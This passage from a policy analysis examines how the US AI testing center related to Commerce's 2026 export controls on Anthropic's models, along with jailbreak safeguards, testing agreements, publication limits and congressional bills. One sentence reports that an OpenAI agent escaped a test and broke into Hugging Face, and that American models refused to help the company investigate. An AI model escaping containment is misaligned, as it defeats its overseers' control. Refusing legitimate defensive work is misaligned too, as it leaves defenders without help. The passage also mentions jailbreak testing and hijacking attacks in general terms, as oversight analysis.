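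The claim about internet access was bolder, because BIS had told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January, the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked it. Commerce's June 2026 legal claim against an American developer was also broader than the one BIS made against Chinese companies in its remote-access rule of November 19, 2026. That rule requires licenses for exporting chips but not for using them over the internet.

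The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national, including British and Japanese users. One practical argument for the broader scope is that a Chinese or Russian agency could open an account from a third country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to justify a worldwide requirement.

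Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics also saw a conflict with Trump's executive order, which had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models ten days earlier.

Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. If Anthropic had applied for a license, Defense, Energy and State would have had a right to review the application, but they had no right to review the letter that created the requirement. The center had no right to be heard on either, so any influence it had before June 12 depended on Lutnick or his staff asking for its view.

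### The talks and the partial return on June 26

The center's role is clearer in what followed. By June 18 its director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fall joined the talks with Anthropic about restoring access. Cairncross was also working on the technical questions, holding his own meetings and arguing with Bessent over who should lead.

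On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the decision was based on, and who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard. They requested answers by June 26.

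On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to make Mythos 5 available again to a list of approved organizations. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use the model without a license. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time.

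Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus partially returned before Fable 5. This makes sense under export control law, where officials usually ask who will receive an item and whether they can be trusted. Commerce could check a list of organizations that run critical infrastructure, but not millions of Fable 5 users, so for them it had to rely on the classifiers. A test of the classifiers would therefore have mattered much more for Fable 5 than for the partial return of Mythos 5.

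On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Lau and colleagues report that the center did additional safety testing during the roughly two weeks before the general release. OpenAI had received no export control letter, but it had just seen the government impose controls on Anthropic's models. The company told the government that such reviews were not sustainable.

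A White House official said afterwards that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because companies take part voluntarily and need no permission. The center's tests therefore had no more formal effect on GPT-5.6 than on any other model. But OpenAI limited the release while the center tested the model, which gave the testers more influence than they had had over any chip decision. Kessler later said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The center's invitation to submit a model is harder to refuse when another office in the same department can restrict that model within a day.

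### The new safeguard and the end of the controls

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned from July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report, which the company says it does in more than 99 percent of cases.

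Even a 1 percent success rate could matter to a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also keeps records of Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to detect people who keep trying. The new classifier wrongly flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during coding and debugging.

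Anthropic also reported that researchers from the center had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence in the episode that a test by the center affected an export control. It fits Sacks's statement on June 13 that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Somebody then had to confirm that the fix worked, and the center had the skills to do so and its director was already in the talks.

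The test probably helped to end the controls, but it may have been only one of several conditions. The description of the center's view comes from Anthropic, whose product the center had tested, and it gives no scores, number of attempts or definition of "strong". Anthropic had also promised earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The government may have valued these promises as much as the classifier. Meanwhile, allies, customers and members of Congress were pressing Commerce for an explanation or restored access to the models.

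Anthropic's sentence also raises the question of why officials shut down the model over a flaw in its old safeguards if the center thought those safeguards were extraordinarily strong too. Officials may not have asked the center before June 12, or may have asked and overruled it. The center may also have reached its view only later, when it could compare both versions. The shutdown could still be consistent with the center's view, since safeguards can resist almost every attack and still have one gap that officials consider too dangerous in such a capable model. But Commerce has not publicly made that argument with test results.

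The critics' complaint that testing played no visible part in imposing the controls is therefore fairly well supported. Judging by Kessler's testimony, Commerce probably had some assessment from the center of what such models could do, but there is no public evidence that the center examined the specific jailbreak, measured it against other models or advised a worldwide restriction. Commerce imposed the ban about a day after Amazon's warning and took more than two weeks to lift it. The technical work that Anthropic describes happened almost entirely in those weeks, when the company was already losing customer usage of the model and had strong reason to accept the government's terms.

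### The senators' questions of August 3

At the July hearing, Kessler presented the controls as a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Members of both parties were unhappy with how BIS was working. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

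On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked six senior officials for a fuller explanation in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The recipients included Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff. The number of recipients suggests that even senators found it hard to tell who had decided what.

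The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but objected mainly that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after the shutdown, though other news may have contributed. They also described a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because the American models refused to help. The company was Hugging Face, and the intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. Stricter safeguards are not always safer, because a classifier that blocks attackers can also block the people trying to stop them.

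The letter contains nine questions, several of which concern the relationship between testing and export controls:

- What standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and will the public be able to see them?
- What legal authority does the government have, including for restricting foreign nationals inside the United States?
- Which agencies evaluate the risk, and which make the decision? The senators asked specifically about the roles of Commerce, the center, NIST and the National Security Agency, among others.
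- Can independent experts take part in the testing?
- How can a company see and answer the evidence, fix the problem and appeal?
- How will officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a developer can repair, and both from a capability that is too dangerous to release?

The senators also asked how the government keeps records when officials threaten export controls and informally request changes to a model. The question would cover a developer that adds a classifier or delays a release without receiving a formal order.

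They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Kessler had already answered part of the question about agencies in his July testimony by naming the center as the office that assesses models and defending Commerce's power to act without other departments' approval. He left the question about appeals open. An exporter whose license application BIS intends to deny has 20 days to respond, whereas Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls before the letter and, by its own account, received no written evidence to answer.

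## April to December 2026: leadership, publication and the White House

Chris Fall had directed the center for about two months when he joined the talks with Anthropic in June 2026. He resigned in July, the second director to leave that year. Meanwhile, White House officials made decisions about the center that Commerce would normally make, including who ran it and what it could publish.

### Two directors and an acting head

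In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It is unclear whether Burns left the center altogether. Mitchell (2026) first wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he would leave, but later withdrew the statement.

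Fall took over the same month. When Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20, an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, citing press reports, wrote in August that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The public record does not establish which account is right.

Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on June 30, also became acting head of the center. Commerce promised a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none in November, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

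Raman was formally a more senior head for the center, since NIST's director is an under secretary of Commerce, the same rank as Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. But Raman also had to run the rest of NIST, so he had less time than a full-time director to press the center's views on export officials.

### The May agreements and their missing web page

On May 5, Commerce announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center could now test models from five of the leading American developers before release. Fortune (2026) reported that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

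The public has seen very few of those results. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Later in May, Commerce took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation. It does not seem to have canceled the agreements. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

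### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before Commerce imposed the controls on Anthropic. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at hacking. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The review would work as follows:

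1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.
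4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as utilities can fix their systems before the model spreads.

Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to develop the tests, set the threshold and design the framework. They had 30 days for some related tasks, such as setting up a Treasury clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The threshold in Trump's order is based on directly testing for a dangerous ability, so it targets risk better than Biden's, which counted computing operations. But the tests are classified, so a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

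The order divides the work like this:

| Task | Who leads | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified hacking tests and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Decide whether a model is covered | NSA's director | Not on the list of those to consult |
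| Run the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Not on the list of those to consult |

NIST thus gained a right to be consulted that it does not have under the export control rules. But the right applies only to the design of the process, not to decisions about particular models. The order names neither the center nor BIS.

One argument for this division is that the NSA has long experience of hacking and keeping secrets, while the center's task list limits it to leading unclassified tests. The center could have continued to test for biological and chemical dangers, examine Chinese models and write guidelines, leaving the most sensitive hacking tests to the NSA.

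However, the center already led a group that did much the same work. Its TRAINS taskforce, which included the NSA, was still expanding in May, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Gizmodo, citing people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

CISA, one of the three lead agencies, had lost a third of its employees and almost all its top career managers under the administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

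### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the report names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Unnamed sources said the reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could continue testing and share its results inside the government.

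A detailed report on an unreleased American model could show attackers which methods work, so there is good reason to keep some results secret. The case for withholding summary scores for a Chinese open-weight model is much weaker, because anyone can download and test it. Officials could have protected the dangerous details with a narrower rule.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to help manage the center, according to a senior Commerce official quoted by The Information. This may explain how Cairncross, who works at the White House and not at Commerce, could give orders to an office inside NIST. The official had some reason to present a loss of control as an invitation. Either way, the two men were involved in running the center well before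 the press reported it in October.

### What the center published afterwards

The center published two assessments of Chinese models within seven weeks of the reported halt. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. On July 23 it released the assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability that it had conducted with its British counterpart.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By the center's measurements, the best Chinese model was therefore about six months behind American models overall and about four months behind in hacking. In May the center had put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. The new findings were awkward for the Commerce Department,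 which had advertised American dominance.

The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also reports that the model had better security. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked against it, although attacks the center developed for each model were more successful. Its refusals were inconsistent: it turned down most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when testers had it develop working attacks as an agent.

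The center also published some results for American models for comparison. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with some of its safeguards switched off, scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

No official has explained why these reports could appear during the pause. Perhaps the instruction was aimed mainly at American models, or officials approved each exception. All five assessments the center published between September 2025 and July 2026 were of Chinese models, so the exceptions continued an existing pattern. Officials also seem to have selected reports by subject rather than by result, since they would probably have held back the one on GLM-5.2 if they were releasing only flattering results.

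After July the center appears to have published no assessment of any particular model, judging by NIST's list of AI news in early December. It did continue to publish guidance:

- **Incidents.** After the renaming in the autumn, it published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and test models.
- **Uplift.** On November 24 it published a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much AI helps its users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft, numbered NIST SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027.

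The center stopped reporting results for particular models after July, but it still publishes methods. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported, in a story on ABC News dated November 8, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The methods are useful to export officials because uplift is close to what they need to know about a model that an adversary might obtain. But officials cannot learn how much uplift a given model provides from a guide to measuring it.

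### Letters from Budd and Khanna

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a letter on June 26. Budd (2026) argued that the center's public work on Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones and that open results helped American researchers. He asked the administration to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he already thought the White House was in charge.

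Budd also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because one sentence mentions both the threshold and the sharing of results, and the next gives the director power over "such a determination", which may refer only to the threshold. If Budd is right, the NSA could withhold a model's test results even from its developer.

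The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after Budd wrote. The letter may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

On August 13, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the center had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The center had reported such results for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment has none either, though it covered only hacking.

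Khanna was asking the administration to follow its own AI Action Plan, which directed the center to test Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. The plan called for publishing the results only "as appropriate", so leaving them out did not necessarily violate it. The center may also have had doubts about how it scored the test. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the center stopped running the test or only stopped publishing the results.

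The missing results are also some evidence against the suspicion that Commerce's trade mission decides what the center publishes. Findings of censorship make Chinese models less attractive to foreign buyers, so a department concerned mainly with selling American AI would have wanted them published. Secrecy, a shortage of staff or White House politics seem more likely reasons for their absence.

Khanna asked for answers by September 1 on the removal of Burns and Fall, the missing page on the agreements, the blocked reports, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also asked how Commerce planned to deal with dangerous open-weight models while the center had no permanent director.

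### The new name and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 22 Trump announced that the United States would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He then signed an order telling agencies to use the new term in official communications and other non-statutory documents. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the change as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve the industry's image.

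The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming is much weaker evidence about the center's purpose than the one in June 2025, because the administration was changing the term across the government and the center kept nearly the same task list.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate US AI strategy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its three co-leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). None of the leaders comes from Commerce, even though the department has both the testing center and the export control bureau.

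Days earlier, technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that describes four layers of safety controls. The center would be an obvious choice to check whether the companies comply, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

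Four weeks later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story on ABC News does not name. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, or the White House may have settled for an informal version of the plan. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

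Critics told the Associated Press that the center might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Their concern has some support, since the White House had removed a director within days, apparently in part because of his former employer, and one of the center's prospective supervisors had helped order the publication halt.

But the center was not independent before. The Secretary of Commerce could already direct its work, and Lutnick had used its DeepSeek results to promote American products. It stands to lose the protection of being part of NIST, which routinely publishes its methods and has a reputation among engineers to defend. White House advisers have less reason than NIST to let technical staff publish findings that embarrass the President.

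Others argued that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The argument about influence is fairly strong, because testers who work near Cairncross would be more likely to be consulted before a decision. Transformer concluded that the center was only peripherally involved in the export controls on Anthropic, although the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. The White House also needed technical help. In June Axios reported that Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave and that the administration was losing technical expertise as people left.

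The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the center's budget of about $10 million a year. Moving the center's leaders does not change that, though White House officials could ask for more money.

Both sides may be right, because an office can gain influence in private while publishing less. So far, the evidence that the center has lost freedom to publish is stronger than the evidence that it has gained influence. Officials have already restricted what it publishes, while no public decision since October shows its influence. The center had no visible part in the first major test of that influence, the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. But officials had been working on that rule for some time, so it may be too early to judge.

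### What remains of the link with BIS

BIS can still ask the center for its view, since most of the center's staff remain in NIST and Lutnick formally heads both offices. But if the center's senior officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, Kessler may need the White House's agreement before those officials spend weeks on a question for BIS, such as how access to better chips has affected Chinese models. An informal arrangement makes this harder because nobody has published a rule on whose requests come first.

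Being in the same department as BIS did not get the center into the White House's first discussions about Mythos in June. Transformer cites a Politico list of the officials who took part, which includes Lutnick and Kessler but not Fall, who joined the talks only later. BIS and the center could meet more often if the White House invited both, which it could do wherever in the government the center was located.

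A move would also give Lutnick less control over test results for models that his department helps to sell abroad. A conflict of interest would remain, because Kratsios heads the White House science office, which Lutnick must consult when choosing priority export packages.

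## 2026: bills and arguments over where AI testing should sit

Congress funds the center but has never passed a law establishing it, so a Secretary of Commerce could rename it, shrink it or close it. In 2026 members of both parties tried to change that. Some wanted to keep the center in the Commerce Department and write it into law, while others wanted to give AI testing to another department or a new agency.

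### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on June 18, six days after Commerce imposed the controls on Anthropic's models. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, led the bill with him. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25.

The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. It would authorize up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want to endanger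 the bill. Transformer instead attributes the amount to a House rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 on technical experts, whom the Secretary could hire outside normal civil service rules and pay up to the Vice President's salary. The center could hire any number of other staff, but at ordinary government salaries, which are far below what AI companies pay. The House Science Committee added three tasks: developing standards for AI agents, researching how models reach their outputs, and tracking how far AI can do AI research by itself.

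The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. In February, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a related bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. It too would write the center into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

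### What the bill would change for export controls

The text before the House Science Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), does not mention BIS or export controls. It gives the center no duty to advise BIS and no right to be heard on licenses, chip rules or the Entity List. The director would have to consult the White House science office, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies, without any requirement that they consult the director.

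Three other provisions would still affect export decisions.

The director would get a seat in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's staff convenes, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The provision would not cover license reviews, which Commerce runs, but it might have covered the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, because the Council helped to direct that rule. It would probably have given the center more influence over the rule than sharing a department with BIS did.

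The bill would also require the Secretary to send Congress an annual comparison of American AI with that of foreign adversaries. The center's work on the capability lag would then continue even if officials stopped its public reports, though the comparison would not have to be public.

The provision most likely to cause trouble would bar any government from using information a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was not allowed to base export controls on anything the center learned through its voluntary access to Fable 5. It is unclear whether the provision covers the center's own test results or only what the company hands over. Either way, it would not have covered Amazon's finding, because Amazon took the finding to the Treasury, not the center, and the bill protects only the company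 that supplies the information. It also would not affect tests of Chinese open-weight models.

The bill does little to protect the center's independence. It says the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it. The director has no fixed term, so a Secretary who disliked a report could replace the director who wanted to publish it. The bill does call for the center to follow NIST's usual review procedures for publications, "as determined practicable and appropriate".

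It also lets the Secretary study whether to move the center to another agency within Commerce or make it an agency of its own. BIS, the export control bureau, is a Commerce agency, so the study could consider moving the center there. But the study is optional, and the Secretary would be studying a question that affects their own authority over the center.

### Obernolte's larger bills

H.R. 9363 grew out of a much broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have given the center $100 million a year for three years and let it charge the largest developers fees. The center would have licensed private auditors to check developers' safety plans. The draft placed the center in Commerce but outside NIST.

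The draft comes closest to creating a duty to advise BIS. The director would advise "the Secretary, the President, and other Federal agencies" on the safety and security of advanced AI, including its implications for national security. That would cover questions from BIS about a chip or a model, but the draft would not require BIS to ask them or wait for an answer.

Most Democrats opposed the draft because it would have overridden many state AI laws, and the sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to write rules, receive reports of dangerous incidents and license auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Commerce would then have a regulator of AI developers alongside its testers and its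 export licensing bureau, all under the Secretary who promotes the industry's exports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) last listed the bill as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* lists funding for BIS and for the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports and protects companies from unfair foreign competition.

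| Office | Yearly funding |
|---|---|
| International Trade Administration | $582 million |
| BIS | $235 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million to $90 million |
| The center | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |

The British figure is an estimate from two comparisons. An Associated Press story on ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the center's budget, and puts the British institute's at almost six times the resulting $15 million. That implies just under $90 million, fairly close to the first estimate. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times the center's staff. If the center has 20 to 30 employees, as Mahmood told Congress, the institute has at least 60 and probably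 many more.

The difference shows in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which each list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the center. The center may have reported some privately, but developers have little reason to credit only one of the two governments.

Britain offers only limited evidence on where testing should sit. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants the technology to succeed. A different department licenses British exports. The institute cannot regulate developers either. It seems to have gained influence through money, staff and personal ties. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI. H.R. 9363 would bring the center to about a quarter of the institute's budget, and Obernolte's withdrawn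 amendment would have taken it slightly above.

### The case for keeping testing in Commerce

The four senators who proposed a licensing framework in 2024 gave the simplest reason for choosing Commerce, that it already had NIST and BIS. Because both are in Commerce, one secretary can order a test and act on the result without asking another department to share staff or secret information.

The best reply is that in June 2026 Lutnick oversaw both offices and, as far as the public record shows, used his legal power before he had a test of the particular jailbreak. Transformer describes the controls as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the President, in which Lutnick seems to have been one of the less important figures. A defender of the arrangement could point out that the center tested the new safeguard before Commerce lifted the controls. But the White House and the Treasury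 were also involved by then, so a testing office elsewhere in the government might have done the same.

Another argument is that developers trust a tester that cannot punish them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Obernolte and Foushee's bill would preserve that trust by giving the director no regulatory power and keeping companies' information confidential.

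But since the June controls, a developer that shows a model to the center has had to consider what BIS might do with the findings. H.R. 9363 addresses this by limiting regulators' use of the findings, which undermines the senators' argument for a single department. Congress will find it hard to encourage American developers to be open with the center while letting BIS act on whatever they reveal. This conflict doesn't arise for Chinese open-weight models.

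Supporters of the bill also say that the government doesn't need a new agency. The center already has testers, agreements with developers and tested methods, which a new agency would have to acquire. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" in her opening statement at the markup (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made a related point in September when he praised two lawmakers for confronting the risks of superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach" than their proposed ban.

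Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave the best reply, although he favors strengthening the center. He told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do about what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, but it would not make anyone act on its advice.

### The case against

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. The members worried that Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. Commerce spends about 58 times as much on its trade promotion agency as on the center, which supports their concern. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists BIS among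 the agencies that together help businesses "compete internationally, protect national security, and grow".

The other departments have conflicts of interest too. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Defense buys AI systems and has been fighting Anthropic in court over the limits the company puts on the use of its AI. State wants allies to buy American technology. Moving the testing would therefore replace one conflict with another, although Energy's is narrower because it does not have to increase the sales of the companies it would test.

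Others object that a voluntary system depends on the companies it examines. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that relying on commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has a bill to make testing mandatory and put it in the Department of Energy. The bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part and set a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki, a site that republishes bills.

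No leading developer is publicly known to have withdrawn from its agreement with the center, and since June withdrawing would be risky. The British institute finds many weaknesses though it has no legal power over the companies. This suggests that a lack of staff currently limits the center more than a lack of compulsory access. But cooperating is easy for companies while testing rarely delays a release. A developer that expected a bad result just before an important launch would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

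Critics also fear that officials will use the tests as publicity. Hartford made this complaint about the DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, and Lutnick's statement gave him some grounds for it. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. The proposal was mainly aimed at companies that test their own models or choose who tests them, but outside evaluators could also check the government's results.

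The reply is that the center published its scores along with the Secretary's slogans, so readers can correct his claims. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheap and that GLM-5.2 had narrowed the gap, and neither finding helps to sell American models. This argument is convincing for published tests, but it doesn't address the risk of officials choosing which tests to release, as the White House reportedly did in June.

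### Three designs

A September bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than moving the center. It would create a cabinet-level department for AI, ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the department had written rules. Developers would need the department's approval before releasing a model. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the United States would also use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. The summary does not specify whether the new department or BIS would issue the licenses. Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department recommend to Congress how to monitor computing hardware and whether to create a new agency, according to Congress Docket.

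The table compares three designs using the questions from the first section. The middle one is a center established by law inside Commerce, with a fixed-term director, a right to publish and a formal advisory role in export licensing. No bill described here includes all of these features. The last is a separate safety regulator that also controls exports of computing power, which goes beyond what Sanders and Casar specify.

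| Question | Present arrangement | Center with legal rights in Commerce | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the center asked before the decision? | Only if officials choose to ask | Yes, for the cases Congress specifies | Its testers would work for the agency that decides |
| Can its evidence change the terms? | Yes, but no chip decision is known to have changed | More likely, if BIS has to answer the advice in writing | Yes, directly |
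| Does a rule require that it be heard? | No | Yes | Yes, if the law requires a test before a decision |
| Can it publish an unwelcome finding? | Only if its superiors allow it | Yes, apart from classified details | Yes, if the law says so, but it might hesitate to publish evidence against its own decisions |

H.R. 9363 falls between the first two columns because it would give the center a right to be heard in the White House but not at BIS.

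A fixed term would help only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissing the director. The Supreme Court has struck down such limits for the heads of some agencies with regulatory powers. A director who only tests and advises might be more likely to keep that protection than the head of a regulator, which is one advantage of leaving the center without power over companies.

The separate regulator would give testers the most influence, but it would both run the tests and decide on licenses. If it denied a license based on its own measurements, the rest of the government might lack the skill to challenge them. People would also blame the regulator for a disaster but seldom for a lost sale, so it might deny too many licenses, just as Commerce might approve too many.

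### A hypothetical chip sale

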